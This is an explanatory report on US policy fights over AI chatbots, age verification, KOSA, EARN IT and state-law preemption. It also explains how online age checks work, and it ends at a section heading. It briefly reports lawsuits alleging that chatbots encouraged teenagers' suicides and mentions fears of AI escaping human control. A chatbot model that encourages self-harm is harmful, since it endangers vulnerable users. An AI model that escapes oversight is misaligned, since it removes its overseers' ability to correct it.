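# Conflicts over age verification, privacy and open models between child-protection and AI safety advocates

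## The three camps and what each wants

The GUARD Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would make companies check the age of everyone who uses an AI chatbot. It would also bar minors from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. Many child-protection groups welcome age checks because a company cannot keep minors away from a product without knowing which users are minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, opposes them. By its reading of the bill, adults would also have to give up privacy, and the age checks could extend to search engines that use AI. The dispute is barely relevant to people whose main worry is that an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon, because that person is probably over 18.

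Child-protection groups mainly aim to protect minors from harm online, AI safety groups mainly aim to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and civil-liberties groups defend privacy and free expression. Since 2025, child-protection and AI safety groups have campaigned together for rules on AI companies and against preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Common Sense Media (2025) and three partners led 77 organisations in a letter against it. But child-protection and AI safety groups want different things from the rules they are defending. Both also need civil-liberties groups as allies, and those groups oppose much of what child-protection groups ask for.

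State law matters so much here because state legislatures have been considering many bills on chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counted around 100 that year, of which governors had signed 16. It also cited a 2026 Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots.

### Child-protection groups

Common Sense Media is best known for rating films, apps and games for parents. Fairplay campaigns against marketing to children, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse. They fear that AI products will harm children in private conversations that no adult sees. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf recounts Matthew Raine's testimony to senators in September 2025 that a chatbot had encouraged his sixteen-year-old son Adam to take his own life. The Raines are suing OpenAI for wrongful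 death.

The remedies start with keeping children away from dangerous products. In October 2026, Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether after testing found flaws in the safeguards meant for them (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). To comply, a company would need some form of age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, whether from a passport, a face or the way someone uses an account. Common Sense Media's report *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* also covers design rules for platforms, duties for app stores and product-liability claims over chatbots, and it lists age assurance among the legal questions still open in the courts.

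This camp wants to avoid a repeat of what happened with social media. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator whose son died after sextortion, complained in Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) that the country had more than 20 years to protect children online and "dropped the ball".

Religious groups in the camp describe the harm differently from secular ones. DeRoche (2026), in *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids*, wrote that AI exposes adolescents to content about "self-harm, gender confusion, and suicide", and promised to take on the issue in a "God-fearing, pro-family way". A secular group can share DeRoche's alarm about suicide and self-harm but refuse to join a campaign about gender. This difference matters for legislation because any law that shields minors from harmful content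 requires someone to decide what is harmful.

They also differ over how to bargain. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group, welcomed President Trump's proposed federal framework for AI as a historic opportunity, provided it included age verification, meaning proof of age from a document, record or credential. He wanted these checks for adult websites and app stores, along with some protection for children who use chatbots. "We just have to make deals," he wrote. Common Sense Media has signed letters asking for something stricter, a federal minimum that states may build on.

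### AI safety groups

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worry about harm on a larger scale, from AI that helps to make weapons, attacks computer networks or escapes the control of the people who run it. In September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. The signatories included Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The groups mentioned chatbot rules for children once, near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

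The laws this camp has won so far mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both backed by Encode, cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to the Institute for Law & AI, such laws usually require companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks, along with documents about each model they release. Illinois has gone further. According to Encode's press page, its law is the first state law to require third-party audits, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger.

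Legislators often decide which models a law covers by setting a compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which the law begins to apply. The threshold is a proxy for dangerous ability, but it is a poor guide to danger for children, because a companion app running on a small, cheap model can fall below it and still hurt a lonely thirteen-year-old. An age check has the opposite weakness, since it keeps teenagers from using a model but doesn't change what the model can do.

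The Washington think tank CSIS compared frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that nearly all of them also require companies to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from unauthorised access. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. AI safety groups worry that no one can recall such a model if it proves dangerous, but outside researchers also learn a good deal from the weights, and the camp has no common policy. Open-weight models also matter for child protection, because someone who runs one on a home computer doesn't go through a company's age check.

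AI safety groups differ widely on how far government should go. When the White House was reported in 2026 to be considering government approval for new models, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, stressed that companies and officials would also need to keep monitoring and modifying models after release. The Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates a cautious approach to the technology, has since asked a California judge to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models until they address the risks. The Heat Initiative, a child-protection group, is a fellow plaintiff, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), which quotes the Associated Press.

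Most of them fear that Congress will pass a weak federal law that displaces stronger state ones. Demand Progress, a progressive group outside the camp that also campaigns against surveillance, made the same case in *AI Preemption* (2026). It granted that one federal draft contained good proposals on audits and enforcement, but argued that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe and that Congress could pass the good parts without stripping states of their authority.

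### Civil-liberties groups

EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Fight for the Future start from how a rule affects everyone, including people it isn't aimed at. In an August letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, EFF (2026) argued that if websites must reliably identify teenagers, adults will have to prove that they are adults by giving personal information to the platform or a third party. The resulting harms are a stock of identity documents and face scans and the loss of anonymous reading and speech. EFF's *Tell Congress* adds that the GUARD Act would shut out adults who cannot prove their age, along with teenagers.

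EFF opposes all mandatory age verification laws. It counts face scans and other "age estimation" methods among the invasive tools that such laws introduce. It has long preferred a strong privacy law for users of every age. Civil-liberties groups are also wary of laws that would require companies to read and report what people tell a chatbot. They want to avoid a child-safety law that leaves behind a permanent system for identifying and watching adults.

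Some privacy advocates are less absolute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the same Senate committee to advance Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. EPIC has also written a model bill that sets privacy, safety, transparency and accountability rules for chatbots. These rules regulate the product, and a child-protection group could support many of them. The Day Against DRM campaigners, who mainly fight digital locks on media, oppose the GUARD Act. But in *Stop the GUARD Act and age verification laws worldwide*, they see "nothing particularly objectionable" in age checks that respect freedom and privacy. EFF also opposes the GUARD Act, but it and the Day Against DRM campaigners would disagree over a bill whose age checks met that standard.

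Libertarians also object to the bill. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticises its criminal liability as vague and its flat ban on companions for minors as an intrusion on parents. The second criticism is awkward for conservative child-protection groups, who also speak for parents and want the state to support them.

### Groups that belong to two camps

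Encode is the clearest case of a group that works on both child protection and AI safety. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, as a youth movement concerned with AI in general. Its 2024 platform, AI 2030, makes 22 recommendations on subjects from disinformation and jobs to global catastrophic risk. In October 2024, in a statement collected with its *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, Encode called for stronger safeguards after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old whose mother alleges in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Encode later filed a Federal Trade Commission complaint against Replika, a companion app, accusing it of deceptive and unfair practices. It was also working on frontier-model laws at the time, so it did not take up child protection later to gain allies.

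One of its partners in the Replika complaint was the Young People's Alliance, a bipartisan youth-led movement that also campaigns on issues such as housing. It promotes a "Human-Like AI Framework", pushes for restrictions on chatbots and asks supporters to call Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. These positions put it close to the child-protection groups. It is connected to AI safety more by shared campaigns than by demands about weapons or loss of control.

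The Alliance for a Better Future, a group on the political right, launched in March 2026 and planned to spend at least eight figures that year. Its policy council draws on nine organisations, including Schweppe's American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The launch release also named the Heritage Foundation, but The Daily Signal later corrected its story to say that Heritage is not part of the group. Littlejohn, who chairs the policy council, traces the Alliance in *Fighting for a Better Future* to a group chat of conservatives who fought the 2025 moratorium. He says its programme focuses on the family, workers, and an American AI that stays under democratic control.

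That third pillar overlaps with AI safety, and the launch video raises the question of whether people will control AI or AI will control them. But Littlejohn specifically wants states to restrict minors' access to "destructive AI companions", and he proposes no tests for frontier models. His slogan, "no preemption without protection", would let Congress override the states if it passes robust protections of its own.

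A newer group pursues both child protection and AI safety. Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, reported in October that the group has four goals: to prevent catastrophic risk, let states pass their own laws, protect people against digital fakes, and favour design that helps and protects users.

### Why they need each other

AI safety groups struggle to win public support with warnings about existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. In it, the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Harm to children is much easier to explain, and it moves conservatives who would not respond to a talk on runaway AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf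 that when she heard of the 2025 moratorium, she first thought it would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur credited the defeat of preemption so far to "people with very different terminal goals", among them bereaved mothers, family-first conservatives and actors worried about voice cloning. But a group that relies on its allies' stories can neglect its own message. Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad" and describes an ARI advertising campaign against preemption that left out the safety merits of the bill in question. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

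Polls suggest that politicians can safely support the cause, up to a point. In a survey for the Alliance for a Better Future, 81% of likely voters preferred safeguards for consumers and children, while 10% preferred letting AI companies "operate without restrictions". Few people would choose the second option as worded, and the result is little guide to which safeguards voters want or whether they would show identification to get them.

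AI safety groups bring people who know how to test a model and what an audit could catch. Parents' organisations seldom have such people on staff. The AI safety side also has money. When Leading the Future, a super PAC with industry backing, spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, rival super PACs that favour tough AI rules spent more than $18 million to support him, though he narrowly lost his congressional primary. Child-protection groups have an interest in that fight too. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), children's safety and AI safety organisations together urged Democrats to reject Leading the Future's endorsement.

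Civil-liberties groups can't deliver many votes, but they have lawyers and a reputation for opposing governments of both parties. Their support matters because technology companies challenge child-safety laws under the First Amendment, and a law can't protect anyone if a court strikes it down. If EFF or the ACLU accepts a bill, that is some evidence that it was drafted narrowly, while their opposition lends credibility to the companies' case. Civil-liberties groups also need partners, because they cannot defend state privacy laws against preemption alone. Yet EFF, the ACLU and Fight for the Future were not among the 20 organisations that signed the September 2026 letter, although Public Knowledge, which works for free expression and an open internet, was.

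| Camp | Age checks | Monitoring of conversations | Open-weight models | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-protection groups | Mostly in favour | Mostly in favour, above all for self-harm and sexual content | Mostly silent, apart from concern about image generators that can produce child sexual abuse material | Split: some oppose it, some would trade it for child-safety rules |
| AI safety groups | Mostly silent | Mostly silent on users' chats; want scrutiny of companies and models | Split | Mostly opposed, unless federal standards are strong |
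| Civil-liberties groups | Mostly opposed; split over checks that preserve privacy | Opposed | Mostly in favour of free publication | Mostly opposed |

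## The EARN IT and KOSA fights and the distrust they left

Child-protection and civil-liberties groups had been fighting over online safety for years before they began to fight over chatbots, mostly over two bills in Congress. The EARN IT Act, which senators introduced in 2020, 2022 and 2023, would have exposed online services to many more lawsuits and prosecutions over child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), first introduced in 2022, would require social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent named harms to minors, a legal obligation called a duty of care. EARN IT never reached a vote of the full Senate. KOSA has passed the Senate once and the House once, but the two versions differed so much that senators said the House's had no chance in the Senate.

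### Section 230 and the precedent of FOSTA

Section 230 of the Communications Act usually determines whether people can sue a website that someone else used to harm them. The provision, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided, so the target of a libellous post can sue whoever wrote it but generally can't sue the site. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress was reacting to two court rulings that together left companies at greater legal risk if they moderated their users' posts. One had dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, which did not moderate posts, and the other had allowed a claim against Prodigy, which did.

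Section 230's immunity never covered federal crimes. Federal prosecutors can charge a company that knowingly distributes CSAM, and federal law requires companies to report CSAM they find, but not to search for it. Section 230 mainly hinders state prosecutions and victims' lawsuits seeking damages for what a service's users did.

In 2018 Congress passed a law, known as FOSTA, that made an exception to online services' legal immunity by letting states prosecute them and victims sue them over sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent of promoting or facilitating prostitution. Within days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill, Craigslist closed all its personal ads, including ordinary dating ads, because it would not put its other services at risk. Civil-liberties groups have cited FOSTA against child-safety bills ever since.

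The evidence on FOSTA's later effects is less clear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new federal crime once in three years and were already winning cases under older statutes. It also found that the sex trade had scattered to sites hosted abroad, which made evidence harder to collect. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers for the collective Hacking//Hustling in 2020. About 72% of those who worked online reported less stable incomes, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The online sample was only about 100 people and wasn't random.

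The seizure of Backpage also confounds both findings. The FBI used existing statutes to seize the site, then the dominant one for such advertisements, five days before FOSTA became law, so nobody can neatly separate the effect of the law from the effect of losing the site. Craigslist's decision is better evidence for the critics' main point, that a company facing new liability will drop a lawful service to be safe.

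FOSTA is still an imperfect guide to the effects of liability for CSAM. Personal ads are mostly lawful speech, whereas CSAM is illegal to possess, so a company that deletes it aggressively removes less lawful speech. The harm that critics expected from EARN IT was to encryption.

### How the EARN IT Act would have worked

Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, introduced the first version of the EARN IT Act in March 2020, with co-sponsors including Richard Blumenthal, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. A 19-member commission would have written best practices for preventing child exploitation, and services would have had to earn their immunity by following them. The commission would have included the attorney general, then William Barr, who wanted companies to give the police a way into encrypted messages. Opponents expected the best practices to include one. In July 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee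 rewrote the bill to make the best practices voluntary and instead remove the immunity for CSAM claims outright.

Under that design, which the later bills kept, states could prosecute a service, and victims could sue it, under state law if users shared CSAM on it. Each state would decide how much fault the prosecutor or victim had to prove. Federal criminal law requires knowledge, but a state could require only recklessness (disregarding a known risk) or negligence (missing a risk that a careful company would have noticed).

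If the service offers end-to-end encryption, the company can't read what its users send, because only the sender and the recipient can decrypt it. But the company knows, like everyone else, that some people use encrypted services to trade CSAM, and a lawyer could argue that adopting encryption with that knowledge is reckless. A messaging service can't easily work differently in each state, so the company would have to plan for the strictest one. Its easiest precaution might be to give up encryption, or to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Congress could produce this result without mentioning encryption in the law.

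The EARN IT Act's sponsors denied that it was aimed at encryption. In 2020 the committee added a clause by Senator Patrick Leahy that protected services from liability for using encryption. The 2022 bill had a weaker clause, under which encryption could not be an "independent basis" for liability but a court could still consider it as evidence. Blumenthal told The Washington Post that companies might use a blanket exemption as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

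He had a point. A company that has ignored a dozen reports about one account should not be able to end the case by pointing out that the account's messages were encrypted. But a plaintiff can nearly always cite something besides encryption, such as a small moderation team or a default setting that lets strangers message children, and then the clause no longer helps the company much. The company might still win at trial, but it would have lost the main practical benefit of Section 230, which is that a judge can dismiss the case before anyone has to pay for a trial. The bill never became law, so we can only guess how many services would have dropped encryption for this reason.

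Critics also argued that EARN IT could let guilty people go free. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so it does not cover scanning that private companies do voluntarily. If a law in effect forces a company to scan, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the government without a warrant and ask the court to exclude the evidence. This objection ought to worry child-protection groups as much as anyone, though it is stronger against a law that requires scanning than against one that only makes it risky not to scan.

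The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives companies' reports of CSAM, endorsed the bill on the day it was introduced. So did the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which called it the best piece of accountability for technology companies since FOSTA, a law the bill's opponents cited as a warning. The next day, 25 organisations, from the conservative FreedomWorks to the Wikimedia Foundation, declared their "strong opposition", and 60 privacy and human rights groups later wrote against the 2022 version.

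Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator who had co-written Section 230, accused the EARN IT Act's backers of using child sexual abuse "to their political advantage". He proposed spending $5 billion on investigators and prosecutors instead. Barr's public campaign against encryption gave some support to Wyden's suspicion of the Trump administration. That suspicion is less useful for explaining why Democrats co-sponsored the bill, or why Blumenthal and Graham reintroduced it in 2022, when Barr had left office and a Democrat was president.

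### KOSA and the fear of who would enforce it

KOSA was a response to documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021, including the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the bill in February 2022. It applied the duty of care to harms such as suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse and sexual exploitation. It also required protective default settings for minors, tools for parents, a way to switch off personalised recommendations, and outside audits. Common Sense Media, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation supported it.

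The first versions of KOSA let state attorneys general enforce its duty of care, which covered material that makes teenagers anxious or depressed. Most attorneys general are elected politicians, and civil-liberties groups worried that an ambitious one could claim that reading about gender transition has that effect and sue a platform for recommending it. The platform might well win, but removing the material would cost less than fighting the suit. In November 2022 more than 90 organisations, prominently including Fight for the Future, signed a letter against the bill on such grounds.

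The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the 2022 bill failed to list transgender health care as a harm, and it later backed KOSA as a way to keep transgender content away from children. In September 2023 a video circulated in which Blackburn, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, named "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture" as a priority and went on to promote KOSA. Her office said she had been discussing two separate matters. Many of KOSA's supporters had no such purpose, but the video appeared to confirm what opponents had been warning for a year, that politicians could use the bill to suppress such content. Some conservatives feared it could be used against their own speech. Students for Life, an anti-abortion group, opposed the bill because a hostile administration might turn it on anti-abortion speech.

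KOSA's sponsors amended the bill in February 2024, moving enforcement of the duty of care from the states to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and tying the duty more closely to design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Several LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project, then dropped their opposition but did not endorse the bill. EFF, the ACLU and Fight for the Future continued to oppose it.

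Those three doubted that anyone can separate design from content. Autoplay does not give a girl an eating disorder unless it plays certain kinds of videos, so a company with a duty to prevent eating disorders through its design will have to consider which videos that design delivers. Supporters answer that a teenager searching for a dieting video is different from one being served two hundred of them at night, and that a company can change the second situation without deleting anything. Both arguments seem partly right. How much a company would delete depends on how the FTC acts and how worried the company's lawyers are, which the text of a bill does not settle.

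On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, together with COPPA 2.0, an update of the law on children's online privacy. Wyden and the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted no. Paul predicted that platforms would censor users to avoid liability. In September the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version with a changed duty of care, and some of the bill's supporters protested. House Republican leaders also worried about the bill's effect on speech, and they did not bring it to the floor before the session ended.

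### The House's version: the KIDS Act

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025. The House took up a different bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on a party-line vote in March 2026. In June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new text. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

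The June text requires social media platforms to adopt "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four kinds of harm to under-17s, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026). These are severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, alcohol and gambling, and financial harm from deception. Another clause rules out reading this as a duty of care. The list omits the mental-health harms that prompted KOSA. During the debate Gus Bilirakis, who wrote the House's KOSA, told members that it dealt with risks including eating disorders and self-harm content, neither of which is among the four. Kim Schrier, a Democrat and paediatrician who also described the bill as partly hers, voted for it and said that she would keep asking for a duty of care.

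| Version | Main obligation | When a platform must treat a user as a minor | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate KOSA | Reasonable care in designing features, to prevent listed harms that include mental-health harms | When it knows, or when the circumstances fairly imply it | Passed the Senate in July 2024; a later version left committee in August 2026 |
| House KIDS Act, March 2026 | Reasonable policies on listed harms | When it has actual knowledge or willfully disregards the user's age | Passed in committee on party lines |
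| House KIDS Act, June 2026 | Reasonable policies on four harms, with no duty of care | When it knows or should have known | Passed the House 267–117 |

Other parts of the package reach well beyond social media. Any site with more than a third of its material classed as pornography would have to check ages. Online games with player chat would need parental controls on it, switched on by default. COPPA 2.0 would ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, counted 12 measures besides KOSA and COPPA 2.0, several of them studies or education programmes.

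The hardest conflict is in the middle column of the table. In March, safety advocates objected that the bill let companies off too easily. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) complained that platforms would be responsible for a child only if they actually knew, or willfully ignored, that the child was there, while state laws could hold them responsible if they reasonably should have known. In June the House largely gave the advocates what they wanted on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), a legal analysis for members of Congress, explains the difference between the two standards. To prove willful disregard, the government would probably have to show that a company believed a user was very likely a minor and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Under "should have known", it only has to show that a reasonably diligent company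 would have learned the user's age.

That concession led to EFF's main objection. In EFF's *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026), the analyst Joe Mullin acknowledges that the KOSA part of the bill disclaims any requirement to verify age. But nearly every obligation in that part applies when a platform knows or should have known that a user is a minor, and after something has gone wrong, a court or regulator will decide what the platform should have known. Mullin argues that most companies therefore won't be able to rely on the ages users give, and will ask everybody for a driving licence or a face scan before anyone sues.

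The bill's supporters reply, according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*, that it contains no explicit requirement to verify age. The text goes somewhat further, because a clause covering the whole Act rules out any duty to collect age information that a company does not already collect in the normal course of business. A platform could argue in court that a diligent company would have looked only at what it already held, such as a stated birthday or a profile that mentions eighth grade. If judges accept that argument, Mullin's prediction becomes much less convincing, but a cautious company may not want to test it in court.

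So EFF is wrong if it means that the social media provisions order companies to check ages, but its claim that they create pressure to do so is better supported. Some companies have already started checking ages without a federal order. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Roblox, a gaming platform facing lawsuits over the sexual exploitation of children, now requires age checks for chat. That doesn't isolate the effect of any one law, but it suggests that fear of liability can be enough to make a company check ages.

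Civil-liberties groups had reason to look for threats to encryption again, and EFF complained of new rules about private and encrypted communications. The passed text, however, cannot be read to forbid end-to-end encryption or require a company to decrypt messages, and platforms must provide their messaging controls without weakening encryption. As written, this is a stronger assurance than the 2022 EARN IT clause because it has no exception for evidence.

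The vote left both camps dissatisfied. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. She argued that social media companies would use the bill in court to claim that they have no duty to design safe products. In the same article, Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that the bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet".

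Leary's fear is hard to reconcile with the clause on state law. The March bill would have displaced state laws on similar subjects. The June text displaces only those that conflict with it, and it expressly preserves product-liability and other injury claims, as well as state laws that protect minors better. Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not a ceiling". A defendant could still tell a jury that Congress had considered and rejected a duty of care. That argument would not legally bar the preserved claims, though it might make them harder to win. *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) mentions a possible bargain behind the House compromise, in which the White House would back the bill in return for later support for preempting state AI laws.

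### The Senate's answer and the defence bill

A week before the new House text passed, Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). Parents who had lost children were campaigning for the Senate's KOSA. In May, they had pressed senators to act on it because the House had dropped the duty of care (The Washington Times, 2026).

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote, with its duty of care intact. It also approved the CHATBOT Act, Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. But a bill to require age checks on pornography sites split the committee 15 to 13, and Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that it failed to advance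 because too few senators were present. Senators agreed more easily on a duty of care, which leaves much for the FTC and the courts to work out, than on requiring age checks.

The oldest objection to KOSA, that officials could use it against LGBTQ young people, had meanwhile returned. Several LGBTQ groups had changed their position on the bill because the 2024 amendments moved enforcement of the duty of care from state attorneys general to the FTC, then a bipartisan commission with a Democratic majority. President Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Senator Markey warned that the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and accused the present FTC of targeting transgender children. Some opponents had argued in 2024 that moving the power to the FTC would protect nobody once a president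 could control the commission.

EARN IT's central idea has also survived in a bill by Durbin and Hawley. Durbin first introduced the STOP CSAM Act in 2023, and the two senators reintroduced it in 2025. In November 2026 Mollenkamp described a similar Hawley–Durbin bill. It would let victims sue platforms that "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly" promoted or facilitated their abuse, and would penalise certain platforms for failing to report CSAM. The senators had put it into the manager's amendment to the annual defence bill, a package of changes offered by the bill's managers. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators like to attach measures that have stalled on their own. In mid-November the measure was still waiting for a final vote, and Durbin, who retires in January, was urging Congress to pass it in the closing days of the session.

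The bill improves on EARN IT by setting a single national standard of fault instead of leaving the choice to each state. But that standard is recklessness, which is what made encryption risky in the first place. The 2025 text tried to address this by giving a service a defence if it could not have removed the material without compromising encryption. The service could raise that defence only after someone had sued it, and critics had made much the same complaint about EARN IT.

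### From social media to AI

Many of the people and organisations in the chatbot debate also took part in the fights over EARN IT and KOSA. Hawley and Blumenthal, who co-sponsored EARN IT in 2020, proposed denying Section 230 immunity to generative AI in 2023 and introduced the GUARD Act in 2025. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which backed EARN IT and KOSA, now has a seat on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future. Common Sense Media, which supported KOSA, led the 2025 letter against a ban on state AI laws. On the other side, Mullin wrote against EARN IT for EFF before he wrote against the KIDS Act. AI safety groups had almost no part in the earlier fights, and several did not exist when those fights began.

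Legal wording from the social media debate has also moved into proposed rules for AI. The KIDS Act's chapter on chatbots, the SAFE BOTs Act, would bar a chatbot from falsely telling a minor that it is a licensed professional. Providers would have to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, show them a crisis line if they bring up suicide, and advise a break after three hours of continuous use. These rules would apply if the provider "knows or should have known" that the user is a minor. The dispute over what social media companies should know about their users' ages therefore carries over unchanged to AI companies, although these duties are light enough that a company could perform them for every user.

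The parties also still explain each other's positions by motive. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, the two sponsors describe heartbroken parents fighting exploitation by "Big Tech". Their account leaves no room for critics who aren't technology companies, and it omits the support that Microsoft, Snap and X have given KOSA. EFF describes the KIDS Act as legislation that "seeks to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging", though overbroad drafting can have that effect without anyone seeking it.

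There is only limited evidence that the AI disputes continue old grudges. If grudges were driving the camps, their positions should have stayed the same when the wording of bills changed, but several shifted. LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition after an amendment. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had backed KOSA, gave a platform to critics of a House bill with KOSA's name on it. EFF has not changed its position, but it has raised the same objection each time, that vague liability makes companies remove speech and identify users. Someone with no memory of EARN IT could raise that objection to the KIDS Act today. Resentment might be why EFF, the ACLU and Fight for the Future did not sign the September 2026 letter on frontier AI, but audits for catastrophic risk may simply be outside their usual work.

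Distrust probably matters more when one side offers an assurance, because both sides have seen assurances fail. Civil-liberties groups saw the protection for encryption shrink between the 2020 and 2022 versions of EARN IT, and KOSA's 2024 safeguard depended on an FTC that a president then remade. Child-protection groups saw 91 senators vote for a duty of care and the House remove it. People with that experience have less trust in a clause that disclaims age checks or protects encryption, however it is worded.

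The same people can still agree on legislation. On the day Markey warned about KOSA, the committee approved without a recorded objection his Youth AI Privacy Act, which EPIC had backed.

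## How online age checks work, how often they fail and what they reveal

EFF expects the KIDS Act to make most companies ask everyone for a driving licence or a face scan. Companies could instead infer a user's age from account activity, accept a token or cryptographic proof from an organisation that has already checked it, or rely on the age that the user's phone reports. The methods differ a lot in how often they fail and in what they reveal and to whom, so someone could reasonably support one and oppose another.

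The two most important privacy properties of an age check are whether the site can identify the user, by name or by recognising the same person on a later visit, and whether the issuer, meaning whoever vouches for the user's age, can learn which site the user visited. A shopkeeper who glances at a passport before selling wine does well on both, because he soon forgets the name and the passport office has no record of the sale. Computers keep records, so an online check offers the same privacy only if somebody designs it to. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods on these and other grounds, based on a review of existing research without new tests.

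### Documents and faces

To check a document, a site usually sends the user to a specialist company. The user photographs a licence or passport and often takes a selfie as well. Software reads the date of birth, compares the layout with that of genuine documents, and checks whether the barcode matches the printed text. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) explains that in many American states the barcode carries no digital signature from the agency that issued the licence. Without a signature, the software can't prove that the licence is genuine, and a person often has to review doubtful cases. The company then sends the site a yes or a no.

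The site needs to learn only whether the user is old enough, but the checking company learns the user's name, address, face and licence number. It normally also learns which site the user wants to visit, and Lueks and colleagues think this leak may be impossible to prevent when the check happens during the visit. A bank that already knows its customer's age can confirm it instead, so the customer doesn't have to share the document again, but the bank may then learn that the customer is visiting a gambling site.

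By January 2026, 25 US states had active laws requiring age checks, mainly for pornography sites. Liu and Scheffler found that 16 of these states name traditional identity documents as an acceptable method. But about 11% of American adults lack a driving licence or similar photo ID, as do 60% of people aged 15 to 19, according to an estimate cited by Lueks and colleagues.

Facial age estimation needs no document. The user looks into a camera, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates either the user's age or the probability that they are over 18. The service may ask the user to turn their head or change expression to check that the camera isn't pointed at a photograph. The checking company receives a picture of a face but no name, and it usually learns which site sent the user. Yoti, a large supplier, says it deletes the pictures immediately, but users can't confirm this. If the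 model runs on the user's phone, the picture doesn't have to leave the phone.

Some sites accept weaker evidence, such as a credit card, a phone number or an email address with a long history. A card check excludes adults without a card and links the visit to financial records.

### Inferring age from how someone uses an account

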